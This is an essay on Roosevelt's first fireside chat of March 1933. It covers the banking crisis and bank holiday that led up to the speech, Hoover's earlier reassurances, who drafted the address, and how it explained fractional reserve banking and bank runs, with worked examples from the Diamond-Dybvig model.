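# Roosevelt's first fireside chat (12 March 1933) and what makes official reassurance credible after a shutdown

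## What had closed the banks, and why had earlier assurances failed?

Franklin D. Roosevelt gave his first fireside chat, a radio address about banking, on the evening of Sunday 12 March 1933, eight days after he became President. Every bank in the country had been closed on his orders all that week. In about fifteen minutes he explained how banks work, why he had closed them and how they would reopen. Banks began to reopen the next day, and people who had spent the previous month withdrawing cash stood in line to deposit it again. Scholars still disagree about how much of this was due to the speech. Roosevelt's predecessor, Herbert Hoover, and state governors had already offered plenty of reassurance, but Americans had kept withdrawing their money.

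A deposit is a bank's promise to pay a customer currency (notes and coin). Banks keep only part of what they owe as cash and lend or invest the rest, so no bank can pay everyone on the same day. A bank run happens when many depositors demand currency at once because each fears that the others will empty the bank first. A run can bring down a bank that is merely illiquid, meaning it has enough good assets but cannot turn them into cash in time. It can also expose a bank that is insolvent, meaning its assets are worth less than it owes. Depositors could not tell whether a closed bank was illiquid or insolvent, and in March 1933 the government often could not either. A bank holiday is a closure of banks by government order. Officials used the reproachful word "hoarding" for taking currency or gold out of a bank and keeping it out.

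### From Detroit to a national closure

American banks had been failing in large numbers for years. Awalt (1969), in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933*, gives 2,290 failures for 1931 alone. Francis Awalt was acting Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of nationally chartered banks, and was present as officials debated the crisis. Failures levelled off in the autumn of 1932, but Awalt saw conditions worsen again after Hoover lost the November election.

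The turning point came in Detroit, where the Union Guardian Trust Company owed its depositors about $20.5 million. It had already borrowed some $15 million from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency that Hoover had created in January 1932 to lend to banks. To rescue the company, officials needed Henry Ford to let the government collect its new loan before his own company collected any of its $7.5 million deposit. Two of Hoover's officials went to Ford's office on 13 February to ask him, and he refused. He also told them that if the trust company did not open the next morning, he would withdraw his money from the First National Bank of Detroit as well. Awalt put that sum at $25 million, though Ford's grandson later disputed his figures. Awalt decided that he could not let the two big Detroit banks open, since Ford would then get his money at the expense of the other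 depositors. At about one in the morning on 14 February, Governor William Comstock declared an eight-day bank holiday for all of Michigan.

Silber's *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009) argues that Comstock started the panic he meant to prevent, because the closure confirmed depositors' suspicions and showed people in other states that their banks might shut too. The currency figures fit this reading well. The amount in circulation barely moved through January, then rose more than 30 percent, from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March. About $1.55 billion of that increase came after 22 February.

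Some people wanted gold rather than notes because they feared for the dollar as well as for their bank. There was open talk that Roosevelt would reduce the dollar's gold value. Dighe, in *Saving Private Capitalism*, reports the historian Barrie Wigmore's view that the whole panic was fundamentally a run on gold. By Wigmore's own figures, which Silber cites, the Federal Reserve System lost $563 million in gold while currency in circulation rose by $1.8 billion, so the demand for notes was much larger. The gold loss mattered more than its size suggests because the law required each Federal Reserve Bank to hold gold worth 40 percent of the notes it issued. By 3 March the New York bank was down to 24 percent. Its head, George Harrison, had warned Washington on 1 March that he would not take responsibility for running it with deficient reserves, as Jabaily recounts in *Bank Holiday of 1933*.

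Maryland's banks closed on 25 February, and banks in other states followed. During the night of 3 March, officials in Washington telephoned governors to get banks in the remaining large states closed before morning. Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania did not answer his telephone or door until they sent a fire engine to his house. By the close of business on 4 March, the day Roosevelt took office, the Associated Press listed all banks as closed in 28 states, some or most as closed in 10, and banks as open with limits on withdrawals in 11 (its list counted the District of Columbia as a state). Historians disagree on how many states had bank holidays, and Silber suspects this is because several states went to great lengths to avoid calling a closure a closure.

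Roosevelt closed the remaining banks with a proclamation issued at 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, which suspended all banking transactions across the country. The proclamation, reproduced in the official compilation *Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents*, set Thursday 9 March as the last day of the closure. That Thursday, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which confirmed the closure and gave the government powers to reopen, fund and reorganise banks. Roosevelt extended the holiday that night, and on 10 March he signed the executive order that started the process of reopening, as the Library of Congress notes in *That First Fireside Chat was All About the Banks*. When he spoke on 12 March, the closure had already run past the end date he first set. Silber remarks that Americans might well have reacted with horror, but instead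 waited to hear his plan.

### Hoover's campaign against hoarding

A year earlier, Hoover had tried to persuade people to return their money to the banks. He launched the campaign on 3 February 1932 with his *Statement on the Hoarding of Currency* (Hoover, 1932). He said people had withdrawn and kept more than $1.3 billion, and argued that each hoarded dollar destroyed five to ten dollars of credit that farmers and small businesses needed. Several people, including Joseph Robinson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had advised against speaking publicly because they thought publicity would only produce more hoarding. In *The Memoirs of Herbert Hoover*, Hoover (1952) recalls deciding that it could not be worse.

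Hoover borrowed a wartime method to fight hoarding. He called in the heads of business, labour, farm, church, school and veterans' organisations, and put Frank Knox, a Chicago newspaperman, in charge of a new Citizens Reconstruction Organization. According to Hoover (1932), in *The President's News Conference*, by 11 March 1932 it was at work in 2,395 communities, and newspapers had given it advertising and reading space worth millions of dollars. A report from that month in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes a crusade, with the fervour of the war days, against money hidden in deposit boxes and old stockings and under mattresses.

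Late in the evening of Sunday 6 March 1932, a little over a year before Roosevelt's address, both national networks carried Hoover live from the White House. Hoover (1932), in *Radio Address on the Hoarding of Currency*, told listeners that the causes of the fears behind hoarding no longer held, that hoarding had stopped and that "The tide has turned". He then called their response a measure of their faith in the country and the "touchstone" of their loyalty. Roosevelt's use of radio to talk to Americans about cash and banks was therefore not new in 1933.

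Hoover thought the campaign had worked, and the evidence partly supports him. In *Message to the Chairman of the Citizens Reconstruction Organization*, Hoover (1932) reported on 24 February that $60 million had come back since the launch. He set this against $295 million hoarded between New Year and the launch, a figure that is hard to reconcile with his statement on 3 February that there had recently been no net increase. The $60 million was about a fifth of the recent outflow and under 5 percent of the total he was trying to recover. His memoirs put currency in circulation at around $5.6 billion through 1932, and Silber's table averages $5.36 billion for the six weeks to 8 February 1933, so the stock probably did shrink somewhat. It is unclear how much of that was due to Knox's committees, because the RFC had just begun lending and the Federal Reserve bought about a billion dollars of government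 bonds in the four months from the end of February. Hoover credits the "educational work" together with "other coincidental actions". The effect did not survive its first serious test, in the four weeks after 8 February 1933, when the public withdrew more than the whole sum Hoover had complained about.

In his February statement, Hoover urged people to put their money into investments or "sound institutions", but gave them no way to find out which institutions were sound. If a depositor complied and her bank then failed, she bore the loss, because Hoover had no fund or legal promise to cover it. His appeal was weak because he was asking each person to take a private risk for a public benefit, and he shamed those who declined. Such an appeal can work for a while on people who are only mildly worried, but it gives frightened people no reason to think their bank will stay open.

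Hoover did try to back his assurances with money. Late in 1931 he had asked bankers to fund a voluntary pool that would lend to weak banks, and Financial History (2023) reports that they provided only 30 percent of the $500 million he wanted. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) then replaced the pool, lending public money. But it could lend only against adequate security, which a failing bank lacks, and from January 1933 the House of Representatives made its loans public over Hoover's protest. Depositors took a published loan as a sign that the bank was weak, so accepting one could start a run. Late that month the RFC sent Hoover a list of 62 banks, with $70 million in deposits, that had closed after runs it traced to the publication of their loans.

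Officials were also contradicting each other, and Hoover was contradicting himself. While he spoke in public of "the strength of our banking system", Awalt's 1932 report to Congress called it a "fairweather" system. In December 1932 Hoover told Congress that the system had failed to meet the emergency and that the way it worked endangered sound banks. He was right, and he had been asking for banking reform since 1929. But he needed to frighten Congress into acting and calm depositors in the same winter, and each could read in the newspapers what he told the other.

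### The governors of Michigan, Ohio, Indiana and Maryland

Comstock gave the first assurance of February 1933 when he closed the banks. According to a press report of 15 February in Papers Past, he expected a plan within 24 hours that would release enough money for payrolls and living expenses, and said the holiday would probably end early. The holiday lasted until the national closure replaced it on 6 March. He could not have known that it would, but he also had no power to make his forecast come true, because the money had to come from Ford or Washington.

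The governors of neighbouring states denied that anything similar was coming. On 17 February the office of George White of Ohio said there was "no occasion" for him to proclaim a bank holiday. On 23 February the *New York Times* reported that Paul McNutt of Indiana had ruled out a moratorium to quiet rumours from Chicago that he was about to declare one.

Ten days after White's denial, twenty Ohio banks with more than $815 million in deposits restricted withdrawals, in anticipation of emergency laws that White had promised to put to the legislature. The Associated Press report, reprinted in the case file *15026. Guardian Trust Company (Cleveland, OH)*, gives the terms. Six of Cleveland's eight banks would pay out no more than 5 percent of a deposit, and the Guardian Trust Company no more than 1 percent. Akron's banks allowed savers 1 percent a month. Dayton's banks closed for three days under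 a declaration by the city commission and the mayor. White had proclaimed nothing, so his statement was still technically true, but some people had not relied on it. A state senate committee later heard that officers, stockholders and directors of the Guardian Trust had withdrawn $2,180,493 in the ten days before it closed, nearly the same period as that between the governor's denial and the restrictions.

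Indiana's case is odder because McNutt kept his word. By 4 March about half of the state's banks were limiting withdrawals to 5 percent. McNutt explained that a new state law allowed limits as low as one-tenth of one percent, so he would not declare a statewide moratorium. Even without a bank holiday, someone with $500 in an Indiana bank could in principle be limited to withdrawing fifty cents.

A governor who issued these denials could honestly promise not to use his power to close the state's banks, but depositors wanted to know whether their bank would pay, and he could offer little assurance of that. He could not issue currency or stop depositors elsewhere from draining the same banks. Somebody who ignored a true denial lost a little interest and an afternoon in a queue, while somebody who trusted a false one might lose the use of their savings for months. With Michigan fresh in mind,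 it made sense to withdraw even if the governor was probably right.

On 24 February, Albert Ritchie of Maryland said he saw no justification for the recent withdrawals, but in the same remarks he announced that the bankers had agreed on a bank holiday for the next day. The holiday undermined his reassurance, because only the depositors who had ignored officials like him had their cash.

### What Hoover proposed, and what stopped him

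By February 1933 Hoover understood the credibility problem. As he conceded in his memoirs, assurances from a government with days left in office carried no weight, so he sought them from Roosevelt. In his *Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt* of 18 February, Hoover (1933) told the President-elect that "you are the only one who can give these assurances", because he would soon be able to carry them out. Hoover wanted prompt promises that there would be no tampering with the currency, that the budget would be balanced even if that required new taxes, and that the government would not exhaust its credit by issuing too many securities. He also asked for an end to the publication of RFC loans. By Hoover's account, Roosevelt's reply came on 23 February and offered nothing substantial.

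Hoover believed for the rest of his life that a few words from Roosevelt would have stopped the panic, which he called "the most senseless and easily prevented panic in all history". His memoir is partisan, and elsewhere compares the closing of the banks to the burning of the Reichstag, but he was partly right about gold. Bankers and newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic were asking for the same declaration, and people who bought foreign currency in January were plainly betting on what Roosevelt would do. But the rush for notes accelerated after the crisis in Michigan, where the immediate cause was an illiquid or insolvent trust company that no promise about the dollar would have saved. Roosevelt also went on to devalue. Had he given the pledge in February, he would either have broken it within a year or have tied himself to the policies of Hoover, whom he had just beaten. Raymond Moley,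 one of Roosevelt's closest advisers, later offered Hoover a less flattering explanation, that Roosevelt either did not grasp how serious things were or preferred to let them get worse and take all the credit for the rescue.

Hoover also had practical proposals. One was a temporary federal guarantee of deposits up to the value of each bank's assets. If a bank's assets covered 80 percent of what it owed, the government would guarantee 80 percent of every account and suspend the remainder while the bank reorganised. Another was an executive order to control foreign exchange and limit withdrawals to necessities, so that banks could stay open for ordinary business. On 25 February the Federal Reserve Board (1933), the central bank's governing body, told him that it had no additional measures to propose, and on 2 March it declined to recommend any form of guarantee.

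Hoover needed legal authority for the executive order, and the only candidate was the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law that Congress had never repealed. His Attorney General, William Mitchell, thought it a thin basis. Awalt remembers the phrase "a mere shoe string". The minutes of the Federal Reserve Board (1933) for 2 March record a slightly more favorable opinion from Mitchell, that there was "sufficient color of authority" in an emergency, but also his advice that Hoover should not act without the consent of the incoming administration.

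Hoover writes that a majority of the Board refused that night to back his plan. The same minutes, however, record a unanimous view that a bank holiday was necessary, on the understanding that Congress would meet at once to pass emergency legislation. Both accounts may be accurate, since Hoover wanted limits on withdrawals and the Board wanted the banks shut. Hoover thought closure unnecessary because, by his count, banks with more than 80 percent of deposits were still paying out on demand.

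Two days of telephone calls followed. On 2 March Treasury Secretary Ogden Mills spoke to his designated successor, William Woodin, in New York. Woodin called Roosevelt in Washington and then called Mills back, and Mills consulted Hoover. The outgoing administration was willing to proclaim a closure if Roosevelt agreed to summon Congress. Roosevelt thought Hoover already had all the authority he needed. He suggested a closure until noon on Saturday, when he would take over responsibility, and would commit himself to nothing before then. At two in the morning Mills rang the White House and learned that the President had gone to bed. The next night also ended without an agreement. In a letter from The White House (1933) dated 4 March, Hoover told the Board's head, Eugene Meyer, that Roosevelt had informed him at eleven o'clock that he did not want a proclamation. In Dighe's milder version, Roosevelt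 would agree only not to oppose one.

An essay from the Cato Institute defends Hoover's legal scruples, which some historians have called timidity, as "not at all groundless". Congress in effect agreed. The first section of the Emergency Banking Act approved and confirmed what Roosevelt had done under the 1917 law, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had doubted that the law allowed it. But Roosevelt was willing to act first and get approval afterwards, and he had a large majority in the new Congress to give it. His proclamation of 6 March rested on the same law, and he worked from drafts that Treasury and Federal Reserve officials had written for Hoover.

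## How was the address prepared and delivered?

Men who had served Hoover first drafted the address, as they had the proclamation that closed the banks. Arthur Ballantine, who probably wrote most of the Treasury's draft, was Hoover's Under Secretary of the Treasury and one of the two officials whom Henry Ford had refused in February. He stayed on after the inauguration to help Woodin, the new Treasury Secretary, who had run a manufacturing company and had little banking experience. According to Dighe, Walter Wyatt, the Federal Reserve Board lawyer who drafted the Emergency Banking Act, later said that Ballantine "was practically Secretary" once Mills had left.

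### The decision to put Roosevelt on the radio

On the night of Monday 6 March, while officials were still sketching a plan for reopening the banks, Moley and Woodin agreed that Roosevelt should explain it himself, first to the press and then to the public by radio. Moley wrote that they both "knew how much of banking depended upon make-believe". He then put this more soberly, saying that public confidence helps keep banks solvent, and added, "There was magic, we knew, in that calm voice."

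Roosevelt probably had the idea of a radio talk before Moley and Woodin did. *The Hundred Days* (Sargent, 1972), a doctoral dissertation on Roosevelt's first months in office, reproduces a thirteen-point list that he pencilled no later than 5 March as a private guide to his programme. The last item is "Radio talks". He had given such talks as governor of New York from at least April 1929, and he made a brief broadcast in his first days as President. Roosevelt himself dated the decision to speak about banking to Friday 10 March. These accounts are compatible, since Moley and Woodin may have recommended something that Roosevelt already liked and settled on a few days later.

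In his memoirs, as Dighe paraphrases them, Moley stresses that the rescue had to reassure bankers as well as depositors, because bankers had a limited tolerance for unorthodox solutions. The presidents of several of the largest banks attended the Treasury conferences, and Moley approved of keeping advisers with left-wing reputations, himself included, out of public view. This was largely a matter of appearances, because Awalt remembers one of those advisers, Adolf Berle, sitting in while officials drafted the plan. The same concern probably explains why Roosevelt says in his *First Fireside Chat* (1933), as transcribed from the recording, that there is "nothing complex, nothing radical in the process", since depositors who could not get at their savings had more urgent worries than whether the process was radical.

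### Who wrote it

Ballantine wrote a summary of the reopening plan, and on Tuesday 7 March he, Woodin and the New York banker George Davison took it to Roosevelt. Sargent infers from Roosevelt's margin notes that this summary became the basis of the address. On Friday afternoon Roosevelt gave reporters almost all of the same explanation at a press conference, without telling them he meant to broadcast it. He also asked "three or four gentlemen connected with the government" for ideas, and two of them later disagreed about who wrote the speech.

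Charles Michelson, a former newspaperman whom *Time* described as "the Democrats' ghostwriter and hatchet man", said in a 1944 memoir that he had written the version he believed Roosevelt used. Ballantine replied in the *New York Herald Tribune* that Michelson's draft had been technically deficient and that he had redrafted it entirely. Moley supports Ballantine, recalling that Michelson's original "lacked precision and substance" and that Ballantine "substantially composed a new draft".

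Sargent concludes that W. R. Stark of the Treasury also contributed, by helping Ballantine. The evidence is a set of notes in Wyatt's papers of a conversation in August 1944 with Emanuel Goldenweiser of the Federal Reserve's staff. Sargent calls Stark a minor official, but Awalt gives his title as chief of the Treasury's financial and economic research section. Awalt also places Stark in Mills's office on 6 March, when the reopening plan was taking shape, so he would have known the plan well.

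Ballantine has the better claim to have written the version Roosevelt used. He had already written the summary, he understood the plan, and Moley's account and the notes in Wyatt's papers support his claim. Michelson said only that he believed Roosevelt had used his version. Still, most of this testimony was given years later, and Moley's own part in the drafting is unclear. In his 1939 memoir he claimed only "a hurried checking over" of the final text on Sunday, but Dighe says he helped draft it.

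Ballantine's version reached the White House late on Saturday 11 March. That night, by Sargent's dating, Roosevelt read the speech aloud to Woodin, Awalt and Adolph Miller, a member of the Federal Reserve Board. Louis Howe, Roosevelt's political secretary and oldest adviser, was also there. Woodin thought the speech great and Miller thought it excellent. Awalt began to say that it was a fine speech, but Roosevelt sensed a reservation and snapped, "But what?" Awalt explained that the text promised to open only sound banks, and that in the hurry there might be some exceptions. Roosevelt told him firmly that they were going to "open only sound banks", and Awalt let the matter drop.

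Awalt was helping to decide which national banks could open, so his doubt deserved more attention than it got. The phrase "only sound banks" is not in the transcript of the broadcast, although Roosevelt gave much the same assurance in other words. The surviving accounts do not show whether Awalt's objection contributed to the change.

Roosevelt seems to have rewritten the speech on Sunday afternoon. Sargent takes this from the memoirs of Samuel Rosenman, one of Roosevelt's regular speechwriters, who did not work on this speech and so was reporting second-hand. Nobody lists what Roosevelt changed, but the text gives some clues. "More liberal provision has been made for banks to borrow on these assets" sounds like Treasury writing. Ballantine or Stark seem less likely to have called hoarding "an exceedingly unfashionable pastime". Sargent concludes that the final words were Roosevelt's. That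 is probably right about the tone, but most of the technical content must have come from the officials.

### The broadcast

The White House announced the address on Saturday, and newspapers and radio stations publicised it. According to Harris (2021), in the Roosevelt Library article *Celebrating the First Fireside Chat*, all the major networks (NBC Red, NBC Blue and CBS) carried it at 10 p.m. Eastern Time on Sunday. Harris notes that many listeners might otherwise have heard the Manhattan Symphony Orchestra or *D.W. Griffith's Hollywood*. The recording posted with APM Reports' *Fireside Chat* (2014) runs for 13 minutes and one second.

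Roosevelt spoke from the Diplomatic Reception Room of the White House, which Time's *Canned Roosevelt* described as "fireside-less". His reading copy went missing minutes before he went on air, so he read from one of the mimeographed copies made for the press. The FDR Library's *This Week in Roosevelt History* (2010) shows the first page of "a reading copy", so either the missing copy turned up later or there was more than one.

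Friends sitting nearby watched Roosevelt nod and smile as he read. He later wrote to a listener that he had tried to picture a mason at work on a building, a girl behind a counter and a farmer in his field. In *Radio*, Smith (2014) calls him a "radio natural" who spoke informally and in simple words. Roosevelt was also well practised from his years as governor.

Nobody called the address a fireside chat that night. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fireside Chats*, Harry Butcher of CBS coined the label in May, shortly before Roosevelt's second talk. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Fireside Chats* traces the phrase to a remark by Steve Early, the President's press secretary, that Roosevelt liked to picture his audience as a small group around a fireside. Both accounts could be true if Butcher had heard Early's remark. Roosevelt opened the second talk, *Fireside Chat "Outlining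 the New Deal Program"* (1933), on 7 May by saying he thought the first had made clear "various facts that might otherwise have been misunderstood".

### How the speech is built

Kiewe's book about the speech, *FDR's first fireside chat* (2007), has one chapter of eight on the speech itself. Most of the others cover the bank run, the bank holiday, the Emergency Banking Act and the letters citizens wrote afterwards. According to a review also titled *FDR's First Fireside Chat*, Kiewe acknowledges early on how hard it is to write about "a very straightforward and simple speech". The reviewer credits Roosevelt with "inventing public confidence".

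Hoover had appealed to the public's loyalty in a broadcast a year earlier, so the publisher's description of Kiewe's book overstates how new Roosevelt's address was when it calls it the birth of "the media era of the rhetorical presidency", meaning a presidency that leads by speaking directly to the public. Roosevelt did take a different approach from Hoover, spending most of his thirteen minutes on explanation.

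Roosevelt began with "My friends" and said he wanted to talk to the few people who understood the mechanics of banking, but especially to the majority who simply made deposits and wrote cheques. He promised to tell them what the government had done in the last few days, why it had done it and what would happen next. He said he owed them this explanation because they had accepted the closure with such good temper. He also expected their cooperation to continue "when you understand what we in Washington have been about".

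Roosevelt explained in a paragraph what a bank does with a deposit, then asked, "What, then, happened during the last few days of February", and answered that there had been a rush for currency and gold too great for even the soundest banks. He then numbered the steps of the government's response. The first was his proclamation closing the banks, the second was the Emergency Banking Act, and the "third stage" was a series of regulations that let banks handle payments for food and payrolls. By calling the closure the first step in "reconstruction", he presented bank closures, which had frightened depositors in February, as the start of the repair.

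Numbering the steps makes the week sound more orderly than it was. Awalt recalls officials preparing and issuing the food regulations from 6 March, three days before the Act. Roosevelt also made the sequence easier for listeners to follow. The printed text in Teaching American History's *Fireside Chat on Banking* has "The second step was the legislation", but on the recording he says "The second step, last Thursday, was the legislation". He also adds that he will lift the holiday gradually "in the days to come".

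Roosevelt introduced the timetable with the words "Another question you will ask is this", and then asked why the banks would not all reopen at once. He called the answer simple and said that the government would not have another epidemic of bank failures. That is a good reason to inspect banks, but it does not explain why some would open on Monday and others on Wednesday. He gave the practical reasons only after he had read out the schedule. Banks needed time to apply for loans and obtain currency, and the government needed time to check the banks. This order suits listeners, who mostly want to know when their own banks might open.

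Then he addressed the worries he expected people to have. Some would fear for a bank that stayed shut on the first day, and others for state banks outside the Federal Reserve System. He also expected some people to start withdrawing money again. His reference to "the hysterical demands of hoarders" was the closest he came to Hoover's scolding, but he described these people as a very few who had not yet recovered from their fear, and he made hoarding sound more unfashionable than disloyal. He ended this passage with his best-known assurance, that money was safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. He then gave a second, more technical account of the new law and briefly mentioned banks that would need reorganising.

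Roosevelt turned to blame only after all this. "We have had a bad banking situation," he said, and some bankers had been incompetent or dishonest and had speculated with other people's money. He said they were a small minority, but there were enough of them that the public had stopped telling good banks from bad. This gave depositors a respectable reason for having panicked. He did not name anyone or mention Hoover. Placing the blame late also helped, because if he had opened with dishonest bankers, he would have had to spend the rest of the address persuading people to give their money back to them.

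Roosevelt then stated the limits of his offer: "I do not promise you that every bank will be reopened". He said some people would lose money, but they would have lost more if the government had continued to drift. This was awkward to admit two minutes before asking for trust, and he immediately softened it by promising to save at least some of the struggling banks.

He ended by thanking the public again and telling them that confidence mattered more than currency or gold. He then used "my friends" for the fourth and last time: "It is your problem, my friends, your problem no less than it is mine." The government had provided the machinery, he said, and it was up to the public to make it work. This partly flattered them, but it also accurately described a bank run. Roosevelt had now told people in advance that if they emptied the banks again on Monday, the failure would be partly theirs.

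## How did Roosevelt explain fractional reserve banking, and was the explanation right?

Roosevelt explained how banks work in five sentences and how a run overwhelms them in two more. He described fractional reserve banking, in which banks keep only part of their deposits as cash, without using the term. He started from "the simple fact" that a bank does not put a deposit in a vault. The bank invests the money, he said, in bonds, mortgages, commercial paper (short-term business debt) and other loans. Listeners who had pictured their savings in a vault might have felt cheated, so he quickly gave them a reason to approve by adding that these investments keep industry and farming going.

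He then said that a bank keeps a comparatively small part of its deposits in currency, which is enough in normal times. He followed this with "in other words" and the claim that all the currency in the country is small compared with all the deposits, which is a different and more important point. A bank that runs short can usually get notes from another bank, but if every bank runs short in the same week, there are not enough notes for all of them, however careful the bankers have been.

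Roosevelt gave no figures. Calomiris and Mason, in *Fundamentals, Panics, and Bank Distress During the Depression*, put total deposits at $49.0 billion in June 1929. The $7.25 billion of currency in circulation on 8 March 1933 equals about 15 cents for every dollar of those deposits. Deposits had shrunk by 1933, so the true ratio was higher, but even a one-third fall would have raised it to only about 22 cents. On the same assumptions, the extra currency that people withdrew in the four weeks to 8 March came to roughly 4 or 5 percent of deposits.

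Such a small share could do so much damage partly because banks relied on each other for cash, which Roosevelt did not mention. A country bank typically deposited its reserves at a larger city bank, called its correspondent, so some of what it counted as cash was money another bank owed it. Richardson (2007), in *Categories and causes of bank distress during the great depression, 1929–1933*, traces the panics of November 1930 to the collapse of correspondent networks.

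Roosevelt blamed "undermined confidence" for the rush for currency and gold. He said even the soundest banks could not meet the demand, because they could not sell "perfectly sound assets" at short notice except at "panic prices far below their real value".

### A bank with $100 of deposits

A bank that owes its depositors $100 might have $10 in cash and loans that will eventually pay $100. The $10 difference between what it owns and what it owes is its capital, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors do. In an ordinary week, some customers withdraw $5 and others deposit $5, so the bank still has $10 in cash.

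Now suppose that frightened depositors ask for $40 in one day. The bank pays out its $10 in cash and must raise another $30 by closing time. Other banks are selling loans too, so buyers offer only 60 cents on the dollar, and the bank must sell $50 of loans to raise the $30. It is left with $50 of loans and $60 of deposits. The bank was illiquid when the day began, and the sale has made it insolvent, although none of its borrowers has defaulted. At 75 cents on the dollar, the sale would have used up exactly all of the bank's capital, and at any higher price the bank would have survived.

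If the bank can instead borrow the $30 and pledge its loans as security, it keeps all its loans and its $10 of capital. The new banking law made such borrowing easier. But borrowing cannot rescue a bank whose loans are bad. If borrowers will repay only $85, the bank is $5 short before anyone withdraws.

| | Cash | Loans (eventual value) | Deposits | Borrowed | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound bank before the run | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
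| Sound bank after selling loans at 60 cents | 0 | 50 | 60 | 0 | −10 |
| Sound bank after borrowing instead | 0 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Insolvent bank before the run | 10 | 85 | 100 | 0 | −5 |
| Insolvent bank after borrowing | 0 | 85 | 60 | 30 | −5 |

In the insolvent bank, borrowing also changes who bears the loss. The depositors who withdrew $40 are paid in full, and the lender has first claim on the loans. The remaining depositors share $55 for the $60 they are owed, or about 92 cents on the dollar. If nobody had run, every depositor could have had 95 cents on the dollar.

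*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of why banks fail, derives two thresholds from a balance sheet like this one. A bank with deposits *D*, cash *C* and loans *L* is insolvent, whatever depositors do, if each dollar of loans will eventually pay less than (*D* − *C*)/*L*, which is 90 cents here. The paper then assumes that a bank that runs out of cash has to close, and that closing destroys a share *ρ* of the value of its loans. Under those assumptions, a run can make a solvent bank fail if each dollar of loans is worth less than (*D* − *C*)/((1 − *ρ*)*L*).

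If closing destroys 40 percent of the value, that second threshold is $1.50. Hardly any bank has loans worth $1.50 on the dollar, so panic prices that low put practically every solvent bank at risk. Roosevelt's remark about the soundest banks was therefore reasonable. If the bank can borrow the full value of its loans, the two thresholds are the same, and a run can bring down only a bank that was already insolvent.

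### Why belief can decide the outcome

Between the two thresholds, a bank's survival depends on what its depositors expect of each other. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model of this problem, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through it with numerical examples.

One hundred people each deposit $1. The bank puts the money into projects that return $1 per dollar if it stops them early and *R* = $2 if it lets them finish. A quarter of the depositors will turn out to need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, and the bank cannot check. It promises *r* = $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left at the end among those who wait. If a fraction *f* of depositors withdraw early, each person who waits receives

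*R*(1 − *fr*) / (1 − *f*).

Suppose only the 25 people who need cash withdraw. The bank pays them $1.28 each, or $32 in total, and the remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives the other 75 about $1.81 each. Nobody who can wait has a reason to withdraw. If 50 people withdraw, waiting still pays $1.44. If 60 do, waiting pays only $1.16, and if 79 try to, those who wait get nothing. Anyone who expects more than 56.25 percent of depositors to withdraw should therefore withdraw too, and if everyone does, the bank runs out of money after paying 78 of them.

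Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no depositor can do better by acting differently if the others don't. The bank's projects are equally good in both cases, so whether it survives depends on whether depositors expect a run.

A bank could rule out runs by promising only $1 to those who leave early, but people could get that by owning the projects directly. The promise of $1.28 is a kind of insurance for people who turn out to need cash at a bad time. Diamond and Dybvig argue that this same promise makes the bank both useful and fragile. Roosevelt was right to present small cash holdings as normal banking rather than a scandal.

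Diamond notes that a newspaper story can start a run even if many readers know it is false, because they expect other people to act on it. To stop a run, someone has to convince depositors and also let them know that everyone else has been convinced. A speech on every major network at the same hour could do both. A listener who distrusted Roosevelt could still leave her money alone if she thought her neighbours believed him. But the speech had to change expectations a lot. In Diamond's example, someone who had expected 97 depositors to withdraw and now expects 70 should still withdraw.

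Diamond and Dybvig also examine ways to prevent runs. A bank can announce that it will stop paying after the first 25 withdrawals. Those who can wait are then sure of their $1.81 if they do, so they have no reason to run. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people really need cash. If the number varies, some people who need cash go without it, as many Americans did during the bank holiday. Government deposit insurance avoids this problem because the government can tax people to keep its promise, and if depositors believe the promise, it may never have to pay. A central bank's discretionary lending is less reliable because doubts about whether it will lend can start a run.

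Diamond and Dybvig's model is a limited guide to 1933 because it assumes that the bank's projects always pay, so only a run can make the bank insolvent. The model can help explain how a sound bank might have failed, but it cannot be used to estimate how many American banks were sound.

### Where Roosevelt simplified or overstated

Roosevelt described banks as passing on money that customers had brought in, but banks also create deposits when they lend. If the bank in the example lends a shopkeeper $5, it adds $5 to her account. Its loans and its deposits both rise by $5, and nobody has brought in any cash. This is a large part of why deposits are so much bigger than currency, a fact Roosevelt stated but did not explain.

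Roosevelt's account of a run is still right without an explanation of how banks create money, because a bank owes currency on demand however the deposit arose. It is also hard to see how he could have told nervous depositors in one sentence that banks create money by writing in a ledger. But his explanation leaves out one harm from the crisis. When banks call in loans to raise cash and borrowers repay from their accounts, deposits disappear and people have less money to spend.

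Roosevelt's statement that banks could not turn good assets into cash is more misleading. Banks could not sell such assets at a reasonable price, but Congress had created the Federal Reserve in 1913 so that they could borrow on them in a crisis. Roosevelt did not mention that the Federal Reserve had failed in this role. Silber quotes the historian Elmus Wicker's judgement that neither the Federal Reserve nor the RFC was willing to act as lender of last resort, the institution that lends to sound banks when nobody else will.

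Legal limits on what the Reserve Banks could accept as security, the gold requirement, and policy were all part of the problem. Correia and colleagues cite Gary Richardson and William Troost's comparison of banks under the Atlanta and St. Louis Reserve Banks. The Atlanta Reserve Bank favored lending generously in a panic, and significantly fewer banks suspended business in its territory than in St. Louis's, particularly in 1930.

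Roosevelt also exaggerated when he said that by the afternoon of 3 March "scarcely a bank in the country was open to do business". Silber collects historians' counts of the states affected, which range from about half by 3 March to 35 by the next day. Roosevelt's description fits 4 March better, after the night of telephone calls to governors. Dating the collapse a day early made his proclamation seem more of a formality than it was.

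Roosevelt also assured listeners that no sound bank was "a dollar worse off" than when it had closed its doors the week before. This was nearly true, because a closed bank did not have to sell anything at panic prices, though it lost a week's business. But he counted only from the closure, which left out whatever the bank had lost in the run before it. He went on to say the same of banks that might not be fit to reopen immediately. The insolvent bank in the table would be no worse off after a week's closure, but it would still be $5 short.

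### Were the banks illiquid or insolvent?

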